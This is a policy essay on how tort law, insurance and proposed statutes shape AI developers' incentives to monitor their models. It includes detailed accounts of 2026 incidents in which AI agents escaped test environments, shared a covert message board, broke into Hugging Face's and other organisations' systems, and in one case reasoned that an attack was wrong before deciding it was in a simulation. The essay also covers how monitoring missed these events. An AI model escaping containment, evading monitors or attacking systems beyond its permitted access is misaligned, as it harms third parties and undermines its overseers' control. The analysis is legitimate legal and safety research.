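In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the first prominent American lawsuit over a chatbot's role in a death. She sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of Character's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, including negligence. It treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. It also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so her case never reached a jury. The case shows that a claim about missing safeguards can survive a motion to dismiss, but it gives developers no guidance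 on how much oversight is enough.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, is more directly about monitoring. Besides the allegation about compressed safety testing, Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. If so, OpenAI had a form of log review but didn't act on the results. OpenAI relies on its testing in its defense, and also answers that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use. The flags help the family because they suggest that OpenAI could have known about the danger. If OpenAI had not had such a system, the family would have had less evidence, although they would still have had the conversations.

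Many more suits followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints filed against the company on two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had already filed a dozen. With a Florida suit from June and a September suit over hacking, that makes at least 27 against OpenAI alone. The allegations go beyond suicide. One man alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

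The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public about how safe its products are. According to Bernard and Hendrix, their evidence includes an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A company can avoid liability for deception by making its products safer or by promising less, which is cheaper. Iowa's separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents is more likely to affect oversight.

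### Safeguards added after the suits

Character Technologies and OpenAI both added safeguards for young users after families sued them, but each time the company was also under pressure from other sources.

| Safeguard | Date | Earlier lawsuit | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character Technologies: separate model for users under 18 | December 2024 | *Garcia*, October 2024 | Press coverage of the death |
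| OpenAI: parental controls, with alerts to parents about signs of acute distress | September 2025 | *Raine*, August 2025 | Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots and children |
| Character Technologies: no open-ended chats for users under 18 | November 2025 | *Garcia* and later suits | Senate bill to ban companion chatbots for minors, introduced the day before the company announced the change |
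| OpenAI: system that estimates users' ages | January 2026 | *Raine* and later suits | California law on companion chatbots, in force that month |

The parental controls appeared about five weeks after the Raine family sued, so OpenAI may have started work on them before the lawsuit. A better test of the lawsuits' effect would compare the companies with similar developers that nobody had sued, but public inquiries and new laws affected those developers too. The safeguards all monitor or constrain a chatbot, and none required the companies to find out why their models had responded as they did.

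### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in what should have been a sealed environment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that agents working on separate tasks turned a file-storage service into a message board, found a way onto the internet and shared it with each other. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, identified 1,200 agents that had used the board. About 700 of them took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

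OpenAI had several chances to notice. The table combines OpenAI's account with those of Forlini and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide the test can continue |
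| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, then rebuilds the storage service and resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords online and break into its servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it admits responsibility |

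This record would help someone trying to prove negligence. OpenAI was already using monitors that read a model's written reasoning on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not use them on this test. OpenAI says the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test.

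Victims usually struggle to show that a missing precaution would have prevented their injury, but here OpenAI has published its own estimate of this. The estimate may be too favourable to the monitor, because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve the monitor. A court would want to know what the July version of the monitor could have caught. American evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but many courts don't extend that protection to a company's analysis of what went wrong.

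OpenAI could reply that it relaxed the safeguards on purpose, to find out what the models could do before deciding how to protect the public from them. That explains why it let the agents try to hack a test system, but not why nobody was watching them closely. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that experts blame the incidents on preventable weaknesses in the test environments.

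The break-in therefore doesn't fit Weil's argument for strict liability especially well, since that argument rests partly on failures that no known precaution could prevent. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, similarly questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Future incidents may fit Weil's argument better. AI executives and safety researchers told Mills (2026, *Scoop*) that they had limited confidence that developers could prevent all such behaviour, because models find techniques that people haven't thought of.

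### Three victims who hadn't noticed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic started the review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

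The models could reach the internet without having to escape, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including one at a security company, and the model then stole and used that company's passwords. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring, checks on internet access or a more thorough review of the logs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

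Anthropic had logs of its tests for months before anyone examined them closely enough to find problems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company later extended its search to 481 million transcripts. Anthropic traced all four incidents it had found to tests built by the same outside partner.

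Mills reports that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These included failed attempts to evade safeguards and tests in which researchers had tried to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. It matters for deterrence that many were still secret, and that the victims in Anthropic's case learned of the intrusions only from the company.

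### Who could be liable for an agent's break-in

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff against OpenAI, but it may have reasons not to sue. OpenAI is one of its customers. Hugging Face's chief executive also said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). A lack of malice would make punitive damages less likely but wouldn't defeat a negligence claim.

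A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued instead. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group is relying on California's unfair competition law and says it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the incident. It wants a court order against further unauthorised access and unfair business practices. Such an order could constrain OpenAI's development methods even if no victim claimed damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

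LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, after the break-in. If the law required employees to have known about the attack as it happened, poor monitoring would help the defence. The wilful blindness argument would reduce that advantage, and the warnings in May and June would be relevant evidence.

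The agents' own knowledge is easier to show. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its recorded reasoning, and others refused to take part. A court might attribute an agent's state of mind to the company under vicarious liability, and these records could then help prove intent. The records in Anthropic's case are more ambiguous. The model that uploaded the malicious package reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Monitoring a model's reasoning can therefore produce evidence for either side.

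OpenAI is unlikely to avoid liability in California by blaming the agents. Lotz notes that a 2025 state law, AB 316, bars the defence that the AI acted on its own. Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability* that Air Canada lost with a similar argument after its chatbot promised a customer a discount. The airline had called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Schneier also describes a June 2026 decision in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers. These decisions go against entity liability because they keep the company responsible, but they don't settle how careful the company must be.

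Anthropic's incidents also raise the problem of how to divide fault between a developer and a testing firm. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that does not mean it accepts legal liability. It has since asked testing partners to verify that their environments are sealed, state what a model may attack, and monitor every run as it happens. If each firm owed only its own share of the damages, both would still have reason to take these precautions, but victims would need to know how the firms had divided the work.

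### What lawsuits can explain

Developers improved their oversight after the break-ins. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company also paused some training, at what it calls significant cost. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

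Both companies announced these changes in August, before LASST sued in late September. Legal action was already a threat, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in August and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. But the companies also had another reason to act, because their agents could damage the companies' own systems. OpenAI's agents had obtained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure.

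Anthropic had made expensive changes before any of the incidents came to light. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. So fear of lawsuits over these incidents can't explain all of its oversight. Anthropic says it overlooked testing in this work, especially testing by outside firms. The economic models would roughly predict this gap, because much of the security work protected Anthropic's own systems and customer data, while a poorly isolated test endangered third parties. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic thought the tests had no internet access.

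The disclosures are some evidence against the strongest version of the argument that liability makes companies choose ignorance. Anthropic searched for intrusions that its victims hadn't noticed, then published what it found. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, though it asked them to examine only one week. OpenAI had less choice about admitting the attack, because Hugging Face had already made it public. Forlini points out that OpenAI's technical report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents and contained less technical detail than Hugging Face's. The omissions might reflect legal advice, security concerns or neither.

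Such openness may not last. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, predict that AI companies' lawyers will push executives to tone down their warnings, because public statements about danger help plaintiffs prove that harm was foreseeable. This is a forecast, whereas Schwarcz and colleagues' interviews documented lawyers discouraging written reports after data breaches.

Published legal advice on AI mostly favours keeping more records. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, recommends documenting risk controls because jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* warns that stored logs are of little use unless someone reviews them or an alert prompts a search. It also suggests that contracts require AI suppliers and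 testing firms to report incidents that reach a customer's systems, which would make it harder for a developer to benefit from a victim not knowing about an incident. Lawyers may give different advice in private after an accident.

### Contracts and lobbying

Developers also use contracts to limit what they might have to pay. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 send most disputes with American users to arbitration, a private process without a jury, unless the user opts out in time. They cap the company's liability at $100 or what the user paid over the previous year, whichever is more, and require business customers to cover certain claims by outsiders. In September 2025, a mother told a Senate subcommittee that Character Technologies had forced her family into arbitration and had argued that its liability was limited to $100 by a contract her son accepted at 15.

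Courts don't always enforce such terms, particularly against children or when someone has died. A cap on users' claims also doesn't limit what the developer may owe strangers, such as the phishing victims, who never agreed to it. Business customers' promises to cover strangers' claims matter more, because they weaken the developer's incentive to oversee its systems, as in the monitoring example.

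In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI also suggested that companies joining a voluntary federal programme receive liability protections, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. These protections could encourage oversight if companies had to undergo independent testing to receive them, but would not if companies only had to join.

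### Insurers

Many insurers have tried to limit their exposure to AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion that would end coverage for almost any claim connected with AI under several types of business policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A deployer whose policy excludes AI claims must pay them itself, which gives it more reason to be careful unless it has too little money to pay.

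Other firms sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, has agents tested against its own safety standard as a step towards insurance. These insurers examine the product, but their customers are mainly businesses that use AI or build products with it. An insurer may learn little from assessing a customer-service agent about how the developer of the underlying model reviews its logs.

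The largest developers seem to have little insurance compared with the claims they could face. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors and publishers was $1.5 billion, five times the higher estimate of OpenAI's cover. Neither company has published an insurance policy that ties its premium to how well it monitors its models. With so little cover, each developer would pay most of a large judgment itself, but insurers have little money at stake and so little reason to inspect its safeguards.

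## What AI liability laws and bills reward

Lawmakers could strengthen incentives that courts and insurers have so far left weak. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but that few precedents establish who pays when an agent goes rogue or how careful a developer must be. The table shows where the main liability laws and bills stood in early December 2026. Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

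| Text | Status | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Under existing rules, but it can't blame the AI system's autonomy |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | When a defect injures someone or damages private property or data |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill from September 2025 | When the design is defective, the warnings are poor or the product breaks an express promise |
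| Colorado's fault-allocation rule | Enacted in 2026 | For its own share of fault in some discrimination cases |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | State bill, not passed in the 2025 session | When the system commits a wrong that nobody downstream intended or could have foreseen |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Model text from July 2026 | When its model causes a catastrophe |
| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft from October 2026 | When its agent causes harm, even if it took reasonable care |
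| AI Agent Accountability Act | Two senators' proposal from autumn 2026 | When it fails to take reasonable precautions against hacking |
| RISE Act | Senate bill from June 2025 | Not for errors in professional use, if it publishes certain documents and wasn't reckless |

### Laws against making the AI system pay

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they caused. It also suggested a compensation fund that would limit the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into it. A manufacturer could then have limited its losses by paying a contribution that might not depend on how well it monitored its robots.

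More than 150 experts objected to legal personality for AI systems in a 2018 open letter, partly because manufacturers could use the status to avoid responsibility. The European Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 the European Parliament itself concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality, and recommended strict liability for those who operate high-risk systems.

Some American states have banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a statute that also covers animals and inanimate objects, and Utah passed a similar ban in 2024. These laws prevent courts from holding an AI system liable in place of its developer, but a developer can still put a risky agent into a subsidiary with $5 million of capital, because the subsidiary is already a legal person. The problem that Akey and Appel measured among polluters could therefore arise even in a state that bans AI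 personhood.

California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the law doesn't create strict liability, as the website Humanoid Liability notes. A developer can still argue that it took reasonable care, that someone else was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do.

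The foreseeability argument may closely resemble the one AB 316 forbids. If a court accepts the foreseeability argument, the developer still benefits from knowing little about its agent. AB 316 therefore preserves the incentives of existing law more than it adds to them. Its main practical value may be that it stops developers from using autonomy itself as a defense, one that would have rewarded them for making systems harder to control.

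### Europe's new product liability rules

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can reasonably expect or that the law requires. The maker of a faulty component can be liable too, so a developer may have to pay if a fault in its model makes another company's product defective.

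The directive gives developers that can still change a model after release a reason to monitor it for problems. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The new rules remove that defence if the defect comes from an update, or the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning.

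Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can also order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The presumption about malfunctions resembles the doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants for American negligence law, although a European developer can't escape liability merely by showing that it was careful.

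A developer that kept no logs would have none to withhold, so the presumption for refusing disclosure might not apply. The directive partly closes this gap by letting courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. Requiring developers to keep logs would close more of it, because breaking a relevant safety rule can support a presumption of defect.

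The directive can, however, discourage interpretability research that would make new defects discoverable. A developer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the developer's control. This state-of-the-art defence depends on what was discoverable, not on what the developer knew, so a developer can't qualify for it by refusing to run an available test.

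Suppose a hidden flaw causes $4 million of expected harm a year, and no existing method could find it. Research costing $1 million would reveal the flaw and let the developer reduce the harm to $1 million, for a net gain to society of $2 million. Under the defence, the developer owes nothing while the flaw is undetectable. If it did the research, it would pay $1 million for that and perhaps another $1 million in damages, so liability gives it no reason to do the work. Consumer groups wanted to abolish the defence because it leaves victims to bear the losses from unknown risks. Supporters reply that companies can't prevent or insure against dangers nobody can detect, and that liability for them would discourage new products. The directive lets countries remove the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old rules.

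The phishing victims would probably get nothing under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. This gives developers more reason to monitor a household robot than an agent that sends emails.

In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill part of this gap. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. If a victim showed that a developer had breached a duty of care and that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, a court could have presumed that the breach did influence it. In the monitoring example, this presumption could make the audit worth buying, because claims over a missing audit would no longer fail on causation.

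In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that the resulting legal uncertainty would benefit large technology companies. Industry groups had argued that the new product liability rules and the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems directly, made another law unnecessary.

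### American product liability and shared fault

The closest American counterpart to the European rules is the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would create a federal product liability claim. Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A deployer could be liable if it misused the system or modified it without permission, but could ask a court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and solvent.

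The solvency condition addresses a weakness of strict liability, which can push risky work towards companies with few assets to lose. A deployer that buys an agent from a poorly funded start-up may have to remain in the lawsuit if the start-up can't pay, so it has a reason to ask about the start-up's finances, insurance and safety record before signing. But a deployer that uses a rich developer's model has less reason to check the agent's work.

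A victim could prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design existed. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes another route, for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". The first test, like negligence, rewards developers for adopting safeguards that are already feasible. The second could also apply to a model that nobody knows how to make safe, which would give its developer a reason not to release it. According to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, violations of safety laws would also count as defects, and a jury could infer a defect from some incidents, which would help victims who can't look inside the model.

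The AI LEAD Act might influence developers even before Congress passes it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* says the bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. A developer that expects a similar law in a few years therefore has some reason to improve its oversight now. Opponents could reasonably object that it is unfair to judge old decisions by new rules.

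The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act argue in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* that technology companies have had long enough to police themselves, and that the bill would still let them innovate. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supports the bill, arguing that AI companies should answer for harmful designs. A federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum opposes open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits, and opposes holding developers liable when a third party misuses their tools. The academics Abraham and Sharkey expect that classing all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, would usually prove unworkable.

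Colorado's rule is much narrower, covering discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as dividing responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. This gives a deployer a reason to check how it uses a system, but it can weaken the developer's incentive to oversee that system. A bank that bought a lending model could lower the developer's share of the fault by agreeing to do most of the testing, even if the developer could test the model more thoroughly.

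The Future of Life Institute wants states to tell courts more directly which kinds of oversight count. Its model bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), lists factors for deciding whether a frontier model is defective, including the mechanisms that let people control the model. A developer could therefore cite approval steps and reliable shutdown controls in its defence. The institute's summary (2026) adds that the developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else substantially altered the model in a way the developer couldn't have foreseen. This would give developers a reason to consider how customers are likely to modify their models.

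### Strict liability for agents and catastrophes

Rhode Island's SB 358 would make the developer liable for an AI agent's wrong that no user or intermediary intended or could have foreseen. Many torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and people disagree about whether an AI system can know or intend anything. Weil explains that the bill lets a court infer the state of mind it would infer from similar conduct by a person, unless the developer rebuts the inference.

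This could make interpretability research useful to the defence. A developer might use the model's internal activity to show that the model treated a false statement as true and so did not intend to deceive anyone. The same research could instead confirm an intent to deceive. For conduct as plain as the phishing campaign, the inference of intent would be hard to rebut even with such research.

The bill may also reward warnings too much. If a developer tells every user that its agent sometimes commits fraud, users can more easily foresee fraud, and liability may move from the developer to them. In the earlier calculation, a shift like this was enough to make the developer stop at log review. A court could prevent this by holding that a general warning doesn't make a particular fraud foreseeable, and victims would still have negligence claims.

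The legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects that social norms about AI are still forming, that state judges lack technical expertise, and that different state laws would burden small developers. Weil replies that governments' limited expertise is a reason to prefer liability, because liability draws on what companies know about their own systems. Strict liability also does not give developers a separate list of requirements to follow in each state. But states could still disagree about which harms count and whether users should have foreseen them.

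Congress may settle that disagreement by overriding state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* discusses a third draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, which would replace state AI rules but let victims sue developers for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties. These drafts would have very different effects on oversight. A federal law that removed state liability without replacing it would leave developers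 with little to lose when their agents harm strangers.

In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal strict liability law, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The phishing victims are the kind of third parties such a law is meant to help. As with other strict liability rules, the Act's effect on log review would depend on how many victims could trace their losses without the developer's records.

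The strict liability bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) covers far fewer accidents. It applies only to general-purpose models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and have caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. These totals apply to a single event or to any 12-month period, so many small accidents could add up to a catastrophe.

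The thresholds make some precautions much more valuable to a developer than others. Suppose a solvent developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1.2 billion in property damage. A limit on what its agent can do would reduce the damage to $900 million. That would lower the expected harm by $3 million but save the developer $12 million in expected strict liability, because the accident would no longer qualify. A further limit that reduced the damage to $100 million would prevent another $8 million of expected harm but save the developer nothing under the bill. The institute would keep negligence and product liability claims in force, so the incentive for the second limit would have to come from those claims.

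The bill also makes all frontier developers in the chain jointly liable to the victims. A company that lets another developer build on its model would have a reason to ask how that developer tests its work. The two could divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. The bill voids contracts that force a customer to cover the developer's liability, and it bars compulsory arbitration. These rules would stop developers from using contracts to escape much of the liability that gives them a reason to monitor.

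A developer that publishes its model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified versions. That should make it test for dangerous modifications before release, while it can still decide not to publish. But a developer that hosts its model would be liable for any catastrophe the model caused, foreseeable or not, with no five-year limit. For an old or unpredictable model, publishing the weights might therefore reduce the developer's liability while ending its ability to monitor the model.

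The institute argues that frontier AI carries a high risk even with safeguards, as blasting with explosives does. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, makes a similar case and adds that under strict liability, judges and juries wouldn't have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required. He would go further than the institute by letting courts hold a model's user jointly liable with the company that hosts it. He concedes that courts have traditionally treated activities as ultrahazardous when they threaten physical harm, not data theft or financial loss. A statute can remove that obstacle, but it can't ensure that a developer could pay for a catastrophe, and the institute's summary mentions no compulsory insurance.

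### The senators' bill on hacking by agents

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy responded to the break-ins of 2026 by proposing a fault-based bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which requires proof of intent. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced the bill by 1 October, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes the bill as one they planned to introduce.

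The proposal would set different standards for operators and developers, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Both could face criminal and civil liability, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

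An operator could therefore protect itself from liability by not finding out what its agent does. A developer generally couldn't, because a court could ask what a reasonable test would have revealed. The developer's duty also rewards constraints on hacking, such as sealed test environments and limits on which systems an agent can reach. It doesn't address fraud that involves no hacking, and a careful developer wouldn't have to pay for harm that occurred despite its precautions.

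The threat of prison could influence managers of a nearly insolvent company, which has little to lose from another damages judgment. The same threat might make employees less willing to write down what a test found, particularly if a prosecutor could use the report to prove knowledge.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators made the economic argument that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified, wanted Congress to go further and make developers and deployers strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths connected with AI cyberattacks. He also proposed letting victims themselves sue under the hacking law.

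### Protection in return for disclosure or testing

Other proposals lower developers' liability if they publish information. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect a developer from civil liability when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals make mistakes while using its AI system. In return, the developer would have to publish documents describing what the model can do, how well it performs and how the developer intends it to behave. The developer would also have to update them after discovering a serious new kind of failure. NBC News reports that the immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct.

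Lummis argues that outdated rules expose developers to unlimited legal risk, and that professionals should remain responsible for their own decisions. A doctor can check a surprising diagnosis, but she can't inspect the model's internal activity, and she may see too few patients to notice that it makes the same mistake once in a thousand cases. The developer could spot that pattern in its logs. Under the RISE Act, a developer that found the pattern could have to publish it, while one that never looked might keep its immunity and its reputation unless a court found the omission reckless. Polinsky and Shavell identified this problem with mandatory disclosure.

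A law can also reward developers for looking for problems. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. It gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk management framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence doesn't protect a developer from victims' claims. A similar rule for ordinary damages would have some of the effect that Arlen and Kraakman wanted from lower penalties for firms that monitor and report.

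Several state bills offer protection for following the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. A Senate bill on consumer AI agents, S. 5051, relies on certification instead. A certificate from a recognised body would give the developer a presumption of compliance, which an opponent could rebut (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Under the bill, NIST would also identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and actions.

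These protections help developers know what courts will accept as enough care. They are most useful for oversight if the standard requires tests of results, such as whether monitors catch planted fraud. If a developer can qualify by writing a policy, it will have little reason to find out whether the policy works. A presumption that victims can rebut is safer than full immunity because it leaves the developer some reason to look for dangers that the certificate doesn't cover.

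### Duties that don't depend on a lawsuit

California and New York have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law lets victims claim damages for a violation.

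SB 53 only partly rewards oversight. Its penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. If the developer in the monitoring example had promised a $2 million audit in its framework, it could skip the audit and risk a fine of at most half what it saved. It could also avoid the fine by never promising the audit. A broken promise would still be useful evidence in a negligence case, so much of the incentive to follow a published framework comes from the threat of lawsuits.

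The incident reports could help other developers learn from failures, but the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If an agent broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the break-in might not qualify. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while others in the industry argued that separate state rules would slow development and that Congress should set a single standard.

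Neither state requires outside safety audits. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required these audits and made developers able to shut down their models. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were.

The White House has obtained promises of audits without a law. Under an accord that AI companies signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported the deadline from a meeting between the companies and officials. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety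 Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Andy Kim warned at the Senate hearing that voluntary commitments might be empty declarations.

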